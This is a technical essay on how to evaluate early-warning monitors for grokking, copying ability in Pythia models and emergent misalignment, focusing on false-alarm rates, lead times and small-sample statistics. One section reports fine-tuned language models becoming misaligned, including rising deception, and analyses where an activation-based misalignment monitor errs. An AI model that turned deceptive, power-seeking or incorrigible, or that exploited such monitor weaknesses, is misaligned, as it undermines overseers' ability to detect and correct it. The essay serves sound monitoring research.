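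The false-alarm rate also depends on which hours are counted. *Random Forest classifier for EEG-based seizure prediction* (2021) divides the number of false alarms by the hours in which a false alarm is possible, which excludes the period just before each seizure. Some earlier studies divided by the length of the whole recording, which gives a lower rate for the same alarms. The 2021 paper also measures false waiting time, the time a patient spends expecting a seizure that never comes. With a 40-minute wait after each alarm, 0.15 false alarms per hour would take up 10% of the seizure-free time.

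How long a training run takes depends on the hardware, so false alarms per 1,000 steps are easier to compare than false alarms per hour. If an alarm stops the run, the rate per run is most useful, since a run can be stopped only once. If an alarm only triggers an extra evaluation, the number of flagged checkpoints better reflects the extra work.

### Dating the event

In Power and colleagues' division run, test accuracy climbed from about step 100,000 to about step 1,000,000. An alarm at step 90,000 would have a lead time of about 10,000 steps if the event is defined as the start of the climb, and about 910,000 if it is defined as the end. The start is the better choice for someone who wants to save a copy of the network from before the change.

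Even two criteria for the end of the climb can give different dates. Wang and colleagues use the first step with 99% test accuracy, while *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires at least 98% in three evaluations in a row. The stricter rule prevents a brief spike from counting as the event, but it gives a later date when accuracy swings up and down. In one run on strings of brackets, with a high learning rate (large updates at each step), such swings delayed the event to step 11,900. This delay was the main reason the event came later on average at that learning rate (step 6,200) than at one ten times lower (step 4,900). The delay adds the same number of steps to the lead time, although the alarm comes no sooner.

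A criterion that depends on the run's own values can fail because of a single outlier. Howe tested five sets of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of public language models, for the ability to continue repeated random sequences, measured as copy advantage in nats. The event was to be the first checkpoint at which copy advantage reached 50% of the run's own maximum. In one set, an outlier late in training made this criterion fail. Suppose copy advantage jumps to 10 nats and stays there. Half the maximum is 5, so the event is at the jump. If one late reading is 24, half the maximum becomes 12, and the event moves to the outlier. An alarm just before the jump then seems to have come tens of thousands of steps early.

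The rule also assigns an event to every run with a positive reading, because every such run reaches half of its own maximum. A model whose copy advantage peaks at 0.04 nats would have its "event" at 0.02. False alarms could not be measured because there would be no negative runs. Howe had found the same problem in the grokking experiments and replaced the rule with absolute criteria. For the small language models in the later experiments, the event is a copy advantage of at least 2 nats in two evaluations in a row.

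Emergent misalignment is harder to date than grokking because it has no single accuracy measure to follow. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored several kinds of behaviour separately. Deception rose fairly consistently, but the other behaviours changed by different amounts depending on the model and data. The date assigned to the event can therefore depend on which behaviour evaluators test. The study used one seed per combination, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

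### A monitor for emergent misalignment

Nghiem and colleagues tested their misalignment monitor on enough runs to compare these definitions on real data. It works in three stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers find seven directions in the model's activations (its internal values), one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For honesty, they give the model five instructions to be honest and five to be the opposite, each with the same 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two groups.
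2. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction since the start. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint.
3. A regressor, which is a model that predicts a quantity, turns the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The main version is a random forest, an average of many decision trees. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

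At each checkpoint, the fine-tuned model answers 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. The event criterion classifies a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the answers, excluding refusals, incoherent text and stray computer code, score below 30.

They fitted a separate regressor for each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), using 48 runs on insecure code, harmful requests, bad medical advice and harmless mathematics. They then tested them on three datasets not used for fitting: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. With three seeds per model and dataset, the test had 36 runs of 13 checkpoints each. Of these 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

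The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. A random forest that used only the training loss missed 47% and flagged 15.9%. But the low false-alarm rate depends on the regressor. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints from the same seven numbers, and a linear method flagged 21.1%. All three regressors had been almost equally accurate on the calibration data.

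The timing results are much weaker. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the danger in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was 0. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full evaluation, not as a consistent advance warning.

### Five errors or five warnings

All five safe checkpoints that were flagged belong to runs that later crossed the 6% line. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe triggered an alarm. The same five flags therefore give four different false-alarm rates, depending on how the rate is defined.

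| What the researcher counts | Flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe checkpoints | 5 of 251 | 2.0% |
| All checkpoints | 5 of 468 | 1.1% |
| Safe checkpoints in runs that became dangerous | 5 of 95 | 5.3% |
| Runs that stayed safe | 0 of 12 | 0% |

The flags also account for all of the monitor's lead time. The published error counts imply that three of them fell on the three Llama runs on financial advice, one on each, and the other two on a single Qwen run on the same data, which makes four early alarms. The four missed checkpoints account for the four late alarms. Each flag adds 10 steps of lead and each miss subtracts 10, so the total is 10 steps over 24 runs, or 0.4 per run. Counting late alarms as zero, as Howe does, would raise the mean to about 2 steps. Making the regressor accurate enough to remove the "errors" would also remove every early warning.

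For an operator who wants to know whether a run will turn dangerous, these flags were warnings. They came 10 or 20 steps before the measured crossing, which would be unusual for random errors. But five flags on two combinations of model and dataset are little evidence that the monitor can predict a crossing.

The five checkpoints may not even show that the alarm came before the change. With 72 usable answers, a model must give at least five misaligned ones to cross the 6% threshold. A model whose true rate is 8% would give fewer than five, and so pass as safe, about 31% of the time. A model whose true rate is 4% would fail about 16% of the time. If six of the 72 answers were unusable, four misaligned ones would be enough to cross the threshold. Some of the five checkpoints may therefore already have been dangerous, with the evaluation detecting the change later than the monitor did.

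The zero in the last row of the table also calls for caution, because all 12 safe runs used the number sequences. These barely moved the models along the seven directions, so false alarms were easy to avoid. Even if the runs were independent, a monitor that raised false alarms in 22% of safe runs would have a 5% chance of raising none in 12. The number data are also not safe under every recipe, since full fine-tuning on them took Llama past the 6% line.

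Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on reckless stories about extreme sports and, separately, on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safety-conscious stories moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the reckless ones. The monitor still flagged only 2 of 216 safe checkpoints, and it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. This is better evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content, and not just to any large change, than the experiment with number sequences.

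### One line for both alarm and event

The event happens when the measured rate exceeds 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate does. A perfect regressor would predict the measured rate at every checkpoint, so the alarm and the event would coincide and the lead would be zero in every run. The alarm can come early only if the regressor overestimates the rate, and late only if it underestimates it. The median lead of zero is therefore what a good predictor should give under this rule, and we can infer little from it about how early the activations begin to change.

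An accurate predictor of the current rate gives lead time only if the alarm line is lower than the event line. Suppose the event line is 6%, the measured rate is 1%, 3.5%, 5%, 9% and 14% at steps 10 to 50, and the predictions are exact. The event comes at step 40. An alarm line of 6% gives no lead, while a line of 3% gives 20 steps. But the 3% line also raises a false alarm in every run that levels off between 3% and 6%. One of the Llama runs on insecure code ended at 4.0%, so even a perfect predictor would have raised a false alarm on it with that line. The other option is to train the regressor to predict the rate several checkpoints ahead.

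Nghiem and colleagues did not measure this trade-off. To choose the 6% line, they compared values from 1% to 20% on the calibration data, but they used each value as both the alarm line and the definition of danger. In later checks on larger models and on full fine-tuning, they kept the definition of danger at 6% and moved only the alarm line, in one case down to 2.2%. They did this to diagnose predictions that were too low, and they picked the line after seeing the correct labels. They reported missed and false flags but no lead times. It remains unknown how much warning a 3% or 4% line would have given on the 24 dangerous runs, and how many false alarms it would have raised.

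### The spacing of checkpoints

A monitor that checks every 10 steps can only measure leads in multiples of 10 steps. If the alarm and the event both first appear at step 40, each could have crossed its threshold at any point between steps 30 and 40, so the true lead is anywhere between −10 and +10 steps. With checks every d steps, a measured lead of L means a true lead between L − d and L + d. A mean lead of 0.4 steps is far smaller than this uncertainty in any single run.

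More closely spaced checkpoints might reveal a few steps of lead time in the 16 runs where the alarm and event coincided. But the 24 dangerous runs had only 95 safe checkpoints in total, or about four each, so even an alarm at the first check would have come only about 40 steps before a typical event.

The problem is worse with public checkpoints, because nobody outside the original project can change their spacing. In the Pythia models, copy advantage was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint Howe tested, after about 2.1 billion. The event happened somewhere between the two. A precursor that first shows at the earlier checkpoint came before the event, but its lead time could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a billion tokens.

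Checking more often narrows these ranges, but it takes more computation and gives more chances for a false alarm. A researcher who changes the spacing between checks therefore has to remeasure both the false-alarm rate and the lead time.

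## A threshold sweep on grokking runs, and how certain its numbers are

In their misalignment study, Nghiem and colleagues did not determine how much lead time a lower alarm threshold would gain or how many false alarms it would add. Wang and colleagues measured both for grokking by applying several thresholds to the same runs. But their test set has only 17 runs, so the true rates could fall within a wide range.

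### How the score works

The score measures how predictably the network's confidence changes over a stretch of training. The researchers compute it as follows:

1. They fix a probe set of 100 training problems. At every second training step, they record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each correct answer.
2. They reduce the 100 values to 19 quantiles, the values below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of them lie. An average would hide how confidence varies between problems.
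3. They join the quantiles from several consecutive recordings into one long vector, which then contains the recent movement of the network's confidence as well as its current level.
4. Within each window of 500 steps, they fit a linear model, a matrix that turns each vector into the next one as accurately as possible. They keep the ten leading patterns of change in that matrix and use them to reconstruct the whole window from its first vector.
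5. The score is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the size of the data.

If ξ(t) is the vector at time t and ξ̂(t) is its reconstruction, then

score = √( Σ ‖ξ(t) − ξ̂(t)‖² / Σ ‖ξ(t)‖² )

A score of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means an error as large as the data. A linear model should be able to follow confidence while it drifts smoothly but fail when the network reorganises its solution. The monitor needs no test data because all the probe problems come from the training set.

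The fitting method is called dynamic mode decomposition. *Detecting regime transitions in time series using dynamic mode decomposition* (2019) used the same kind of error to look for shifts in atmospheric circulation. It also describes transitions that a threshold on the error alone would miss, because the size of the error stays the same and only its statistics, such as its variance, change.

Wang and colleagues checked that their linear model captures more than noise by testing it on recordings held back from the fit. In runs with weight decay at 1, its relative error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for a forecast of no change. In a test on four grokking runs, the alarms depended strongly on the choice of measurement. Log-probabilities gave an alarm on all four runs, two of them before the event. The network's raw outputs gave three alarms, all late, and its hidden activations gave none.

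### The runs and the alarm rule

The task is addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 possible problems. The network trains on 40% of them and is tested on the rest. Each run is limited to 6,000 steps, which allows at most 12 windows, and stops early 1,000 steps after the event (99% test accuracy).

The test set has 5 grokking runs and 12 negative runs, all from four seeds that the researchers used only for evaluation. Some of their runs without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000 steps, so at least some of the negative runs probably ended before they could generalise. However, a warning that far ahead would be of little use.

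The main alarm rule, two windows in a row above 10 times the run's own baseline, is a rule of thumb that the researchers did not tune. They do not say how they calculate the baseline. If it uses scores from the whole run, nobody could apply the rule during training. In runs with weight decay at 1, the peak score averages only about 0.6, so a run with an average peak can reach 10 times its baseline only if the baseline is below about 0.06.

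### Three thresholds on the same runs

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught before the event | Negative runs with a false alarm | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1,774 steps |
| Two windows in a row above 10 times baseline | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1,068 steps |
| One window above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | Not reported |

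The 5× rule detects every event, but it also goes off in nearly every negative run, so the operator can infer almost nothing from an alarm. The sustained 10× rule raises five fewer false alarms but misses one event. Its median lead is about 700 steps shorter, but the two medians cover different sets of runs (five and four), so this difference is not the loss in a typical run. The 20× rule misses three of the five events and still raises a false alarm in a quarter of the negative runs.

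### Why the AUROC of 0.93 does not describe these alarms

Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.93 for the same 17 runs. They say it applies to every row of the table because the rows are different cuts of a single detector. Counting pairs shows that this cannot be right if "cut" has its usual meaning.

The 5 grokking runs and 12 negative runs form 60 pairs. An AUROC of 0.933 means that the grokking run ranks higher in 56 of them and lower in 4. If the 20× rule were a cut of that ranking, three negative runs would lie above the cut and three grokking runs below it. Each of those negative runs would then outrank each of those grokking runs, so at least 9 pairs would be wrongly ordered and the AUROC could be no higher than 51/60, or 0.85.

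Adding the sustained rule lowers the limit further. This rule flags three more negative runs than the 20× rule and misses one grokking run, so each of those three would outrank the missed run. At least 12 pairs in total would be in the wrong order, and the AUROC would be at most 0.80.

The mismatch probably arises because the ranking ignores timing. The three runs that the 20× rule missed may have passed 20 times their baseline only after the event, in which case they would still rank high even though the table counts them as misses. This is plausible because, in another of the study's analyses, the score in runs with weight decay at 1 peaked at step 4,374 on average, nearly 1,000 steps after the average event at step 3,387.

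Hospitals have a similar problem with scores that predict when a patient will deteriorate. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) compare two example scores with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.88. At the chosen operating points, the score with the higher AUROC catches 85% of deteriorations but calls staff 16 times a day per 100 patients, and one call in nine is right. The other catches 70% with six calls a day, and one in three is right. They point out that the AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use because they give too many false alarms.

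### What 17 runs can establish about the rates

For the sustained rule, the exact 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the detection rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. An exact interval contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. If the true false-alarm rate were 21%, the probability of six or more false alarms in 12 runs would be 2.5%, as would the probability of six or fewer if the true rate were 79%.

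The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 45% to 115% for four detections in five runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They found exact intervals valid but wider than necessary, and they prefer the Wilson interval. For six false alarms in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is 25% to 75%, still far too wide for an operator to judge whether false alarms will be occasional or the norm.

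The sustained rule gave ten alarms that were either false or before the event. If ten alarms fell on the 17 runs at random, at least four of the five grokking runs would get one 28% of the time. By that test, the table is weak evidence that the alarms are related to grokking.

The test is slightly biased against the monitor, though, because the monitor has 12 windows in which to raise an alarm on a negative run, but typically only six full windows before the event on a grokking run. If alarms came at a constant rate and half of the negative runs had one within 12 windows, about 29% of runs would have one within six. The probability of catching four or more of five events by chance would then be about 3%. But if the false-alarm rate over 12 windows were 79%, the top of the exact interval, that probability would be 24%. Counting only the false alarms from roughly the first 3,400 steps of each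 negative run would be fairer.

### Five lead times

The median lead of 1,068 steps covers only the four alarms that came before the event, and its 95% interval is 142 to 2,426 steps. The alarm in the fifth grokking run came after the event. Including it lowers the median to 574 steps and the interval's lower end to −226.

These intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed values, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the median each time. With four values, the smallest appears at least three times in about 5% of these samples, which makes it the median. The 2.5% point is therefore the smallest lead, and the 97.5% point is likewise the largest. The same is true with five values. If Wang and colleagues used this standard version of the bootstrap, their medians and intervals are enough to recover all five leads: −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps.

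An operator can learn more from that list than from the median. One alarm came late, one came 142 steps before the event, and the other three gave between 574 and 2,426 steps of warning. The interval around the median is also less certain than labeled. The chance that four independent runs all fall on the same side of the true median is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so an interval from the smallest to the largest value contains the true median only 87.5% of the time. Reaching 95% requires at least six leads.

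The shortest lead, 142 steps, depends on how the researchers dated alarms, which they do not state. A window's score is available only when the window ends. If they dated each alarm by the middle of a 500-step window, an operator would have received it 250 steps after its recorded time, and the shortest lead would be a delay of 108 steps.

### The same rule on other seeds

Wang and colleagues also applied the sustained rule to 5 grokking and 11 negative runs from four other seeds. It detected none of the grokking events and raised no false alarms.

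Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets. Together they have 33 runs and ten alarms that were either false or before the event. If every run had the same independent chance of such an alarm, all ten would fall in the set of 17 only about once in 5,000 times. More likely, the two sets differ systematically or the runs within each set are not independent. Dependence is plausible because each set has only four seeds, and runs that share a seed differ only in their weight decay. The exact intervals assume independent runs, so they may be too narrow.

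Neither set is described by the averages that pooling them would give, a detection rate of 4 in 10 and a false-alarm rate of 6 in 23. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the sets "seed-split sensitivity" and conclude that the second set does not validate their threshold. Someone using the rule on new seeds would not know whether to expect false alarms in half of the negative runs or in none.

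### When no negative run raises an alarm

A count of zero looks reassuring, but in a small sample it rules out very little. If the true false-alarm rate is p, then n independent negative runs all stay silent with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs, none with an alarm | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
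|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. Getting the bound below 5% takes at least 59 runs if all are silent, or 93 if one raises a false alarm.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula and use it to plan small drug trials. One of their examples is the cancer drug cisplatin, which causes lasting hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. To show with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%, a trial needs seven patients and no cases of hearing loss among them. They warn that the absence of harm in a small trial does not show that a treatment is harmless.

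Howe calls a warning rule "certified" after it gives no false alarms in ten negative training runs, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still do that one time in 20. It also helps to set the number of runs in advance, because a researcher who adds runs until the count looks good will report too low a rate.

### Why more checkpoints do not replace more runs

Each training run takes time and computing power, but a researcher can save as many checkpoints from one run as they like. Treating those checkpoints as separate tests is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines it as treating observations as independent when they are not. Repeated measurements of one subject over time are a common case.

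Checkpoints from the same run share starting weights, training data and settings, and each develops from the one before it. In Wang and colleagues' monitor, they also share a baseline. If that baseline is low, all the run's windows are closer to the alarm threshold, so a run with one false alarm is more likely to have another.

Counting windows instead of runs does not tighten the upper bound on the false-alarm rate per run. Suppose 12 negative runs of 12 windows each raise no alarm on a single-window rule. The formula gives an upper bound of 22% per run from the 12 runs, or 2.1% per window from the 144 windows. Even if the windows were independent, a rate of 2.1% per window would give a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 12 windows.

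If the windows are correlated, the 2.1% upper bound per window is too low. A standard correction divides the total number of windows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of windows per run and ρ is the correlation between two windows of the same run. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the 144 windows are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 13%.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. For a warning system, that number could be whether the run raised an alarm, or its lead time. The guide suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum. That can be enough for an average, but it leaves a false-alarm rate very uncertain, as the table above shows.

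Some recent work on language models follows this practice. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) averages over the checkpoints in each phase of training before comparing seeds. It also notes that pooled checkpoints do not all have the same probability of success. For an alarm, the chance of crossing the threshold may be quite different at early and late checkpoints, so a pooled rate depends on which ones the researcher included.

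### A comparison with weight norm

The weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights, is a much simpler signal. Wang and colleagues compared it with their reconstruction error on a different pool of 22 runs, ranking the runs by the highest value each signal reached. The weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98, while the reconstruction error had 0.41, slightly worse than chance.

The low figure fits the other results, because the error peaked higher on average in runs without weight decay (0.78) than in runs with weight decay at 1 (0.63). A high error alone therefore does not indicate grokking, so the alarm rule compares the error with each run's own baseline.

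The norm's high AUROC probably has a simple explanation too. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so the norm may largely reflect a setting that the operator chose before training. In the main experiment, all nine runs with weight decay 1 reached 99% test accuracy, and the researchers excluded the runs with weight decay 2, so every negative run had weight decay 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The published counts imply that weight decay alone would correctly classify 32 of the 33 runs in the two sets of seeds. This would explain why the norm is good at identifying which runs will grok, but an operator could predict that from the weight decay without a monitor, and would still not know when grokking would happen.

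Wang and colleagues then tested both signals as alarms. For each signal, they set a new threshold using the runs from seeds on which the sustained rule had raised no alarm, aiming for false alarms in 50% of negative runs. They tested the thresholds on 4 grokking and 5 negative runs. The reconstruction error detected three of the grokking events, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, while the weight norm raised no alarms.

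With only four events, the exact intervals for the detection rates overlap widely, at 19% to 99% for the reconstruction error and 0% to 60% for the norm. The two signals also had different operating points. The norm's threshold was set to allow a 50% false-alarm rate but gave no false alarms on the test runs, so it did not carry over from one set of seeds to the other. A lower threshold for the norm might have given early alarms.

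Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the reconstruction error contains information the norm does not when they disturbed the weights by about 1% at different points in training. Over the next 1,000 steps, accuracy differed from that of the undisturbed run by an average of 9 percentage points after disturbances in high-error windows and 3 points after disturbances in low-error windows. When they sorted the same runs by weight norm instead, the high-norm windows were less sensitive. This suggests that a high error marks a fragile stretch of training, although it does not show that the stretch comes before the event. The two signals also tend to move in opposite directions in these runs, so sorting by one or the other picks out neighbouring stretches of the same training. The researchers do not claim that their signal is better than the norm in general, and they say that a fully fair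 comparison would require recalibrating the threshold for each signal.

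## Why a lead time means little without a false-alarm rate

In Wang and colleagues' main test, the successful alarms came a median of about 1,000 steps before grokking, and half of the negative runs also raised an alarm. Other grokking studies from 2026 report warnings of 8,400, 12,000 and 112,000 steps. Most of these studies do not count how often the same alarm goes off in runs that never grok, so the longer lead times are not evidence of a better signal.

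### An alarm at the first check

The argument for reporting both quantities has four steps:

1. A rule that raises an alarm at the first check of every run has the longest possible lead time and detects every event.
2. That rule uses no measurement of the network, so its alarms contain no information about what will happen.
3. A long lead time and a perfect detection rate are therefore possible without any foresight.
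4. The rule also goes off in every negative run, whereas a monitor with foresight goes off less often in negative runs than in runs with an event. A long lead time is evidence of foresight only if the researchers have shown this difference.

Bayes' rule puts a number on the last step:

odds of the event after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by the ratio of the monitor's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises an alarm in every run, both rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and an alarm leaves the odds unchanged. If it detects every event and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the ratio is 10 and an alarm turns even odds into 10 to 1. If a study reports only a detection rate of 100%, the ratio could be anything from 1 upwards.

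With some training recipes every run groks, so there are no negative runs. An alarm can still help by showing when the event will come, but it has to do better than a timer. A lead that is always close to 1,000 steps would be useful. If the lead is 1,000 steps in one run and 60,000 in another, the operator does not know how long to wait, and the alarm looks false for most of the longer wait.

### Runs chosen because they changed

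A study of systems that collapsed can show how often a signal came before a collapse, but an operator needs to know how often a collapse follows the signal. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, as in the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. If one person in 10,000 matches a blood sample, a city of a million people has about 100 matches, and nearly all of them are innocent.

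Studying only systems that collapsed can even create a signal where there is none. Suppose a population is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit each year, regardless of its past, and dies out when it first reaches three units below its starting level. Before the final fall it is two units below, and it must have fallen there from one unit below, because it would have died out if it had already reached three. Every extinction therefore follows a year of decline. A researcher who examined only extinct populations would find this "warning sign" in every case, although populations decline in half of all years.

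Boettiger and Hastings made this point about ecology in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning signals gave false positives unusually often. The same objection applies to the eight climate shifts that Dakos and colleagues studied. Researchers can't rerun those shifts, but they can repeat a training run as often as their computing budget allows, including with settings that prevent the event.

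### The commutator defect

The longest of these warnings come from the commutator defect, a measure of how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tested it on modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, by the same author, extended the work to two other tasks. The calculation goes as follows:

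1. Draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take one step on A and then one on B. Call the resulting weights θ(AB).
3. Go back to the current weights and take the steps in the opposite order to get θ(BA).
4. Divide the distance between the two results by the lengths of the steps that A and B would each cause from the current weights.

D = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖η·g(A)‖ · ‖η·g(B)‖)

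Here g(A) and g(B) are the gradients of the loss on the two batches, and η is the step size, fixed at 0.001. In an invented example, a network has a single weight, now at 0. Batch A pulls it towards 1 and batch B towards 3, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The order A, B moves the weight to 0.1 and then 0.39, while B, A moves it to 0.3 and then 0.37. The results differ by 0.02. Dividing this by the product of the first-step lengths, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, gives a defect of about 0.67. If each batch's pull were the same at every value of the weight, both orders would end at 0.4 and the defect would be 0. A high defect therefore indicates that the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights change.

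The monitor repeats the calculation with several pairs of batches and takes the median. It raises an alarm when this median exceeds both 10 times its early baseline (the median of the first three measurements) and an absolute floor of 20.

On modular arithmetic, this alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before the event in all 12 grokking runs at the main learning rate. Xu dated the event to when test accuracy reached 90%. The second paper used SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions, and Dyck, in which it tracks the nesting depth of brackets. On Dyck, the alarm came before the event in all 15 grokking runs, by 200 to 65,000 steps. On SCAN, it came first in 11 of 12 grokking runs, by 800 to 112,000 steps. The twelfth run grokked without any alarm, although the paper's summary gives the detection rate as 11 of 11.

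The paper also expresses each lead time as a share of the steps up to the event and claims warning windows of 90% to 97% at slow learning rates. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and the event at step 115,000, which gives 97.4%. Earlier alarms score higher on this measure whether or not they contain information, so an alarm at step 1 of the same run would score 99.999%.

The choice of event criterion also lengthens some leads. The main analysis requires 98% accuracy in three evaluations in a row, but a later analysis in the same paper uses 95% accuracy. For the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm comes at step 200 under both criteria, but the mean lead is 4,733 steps under the stricter one and 800 under the looser one. In the Dyck run whose accuracy swung up and down until step 11,900, the alarm at step 900 counts as 11,000 steps early, although accuracy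 first reached 98% at that same step.

### Alarms in runs that never grok

Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate for this rule. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* trained six controls without weight decay and reports "no false positives" because none of them grokked. But a false positive would be an alarm in a control, and the paper does not count those alarms. On each of the two tasks, one run with weight decay also failed to grok, and the paper's tables of alarms omit both runs.

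The modular arithmetic paper is more informative. Models trained on two of its six formulas, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked at any of the six learning rates tested. The defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the alarm rule's factor of 10. Xu does not state whether it also passed the floor of 20. If the baseline was above about 0.7, it did so in every such run, and all six runs on these formulas at the main learning rate raised a false alarm. The defect grew by a comparable amount when models were trained on the other four formulas without weight decay, and only one of those runs generalised, and it did so very late.

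Xu rightly concludes from this that growth of the defect may be necessary for grokking but does not predict which runs will generalise.

One possible reason is that the formula can give a larger defect when gradients shrink. The numerator grows in proportion to the gradients and the curvature, while the denominator grows with the product of two gradients. If both gradients halve and the curvature stays the same, the defect doubles. Gradients shrink once a network has fitted its training data, whether or not it later groks. How much this contributes depends on how fast the curvature shrinks at the same time, and neither paper separates the two effects.

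A higher threshold might do better. The grokking runs all reached at least 513 times their baseline, while the two formulas that never grok stayed below 48 times, so an alarm set at 100 times baseline would have separated the two groups perfectly. The alarm would also have come later, because the two groups' curves overlap early in training. The paper does not report how much lead time would remain at that threshold, or whether the runs without weight decay would stay below it. A threshold sweep over the recorded defects could answer both questions without new training.

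For another signal, the same paper comes closer to reporting lead time and false alarms together. The signal is the gap between the second and third strongest directions in the ten most recent weight updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 grokking runs. It shrank in only 1 of the 12 controls without weight decay, the one that generalised late, at step 41,700. However, the paper measures the shrinkage from the highest value before grokking to the value at the grokking step. Nobody knows that step during training, and a run that never groks does not have one. The controls also differed from the grokking runs in weight decay, so the signal may only reflect that setting, as the weight norm probably did in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

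### A scaling law that a timer also satisfies

Both papers fit a power law to the lead times. For SCAN it is

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step of the event. The exponent is 1.27 for modular arithmetic and 1.13 for Dyck. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* treats exponents above 1 as a probable universal property of grokking and argues that they make the alarm most useful in slow runs, where the wait is longest.

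But an alarm that always goes off at the same early step also gives an exponent above 1. If it goes off at step c, its lead on an event at step t is t − c. On logarithmic axes, where the slope of a power law is its exponent, the slope of t − c is t/(t − c), which is above 1 for every event after the alarm. With c = 1,000, the slope is 2 at t = 2,000, about 1.11 at t = 10,000 and about 1.01 at t = 100,000.

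The SCAN runs allow a direct comparison with a timer set to step 1,000.

| Learning rate | Event | Alarm | Lead | Lead of a timer at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 115,000 | 3,000 | 112,000 | 114,000 |
| 0.00005 | 14,500 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| 0.00005 | 27,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.00005 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,500 | 700 | 5,800 | 5,500 |
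| 0.0001 | 7,000 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 6,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7,200 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 14,500 | 15,000 |
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,700 | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | None | None | 1,500 |

A power law fitted to the timer's lead times in the first 11 runs has an exponent of 1.21 and accounts for 98.5% of the variation on logarithmic axes, compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the real alarms. The timer also counts as detecting the run that the monitor missed. Across the 11 runs, the event step varies by a factor of 68 and the alarm step by a factor of only about 4, so the lead time depends almost entirely on how late the network groks.

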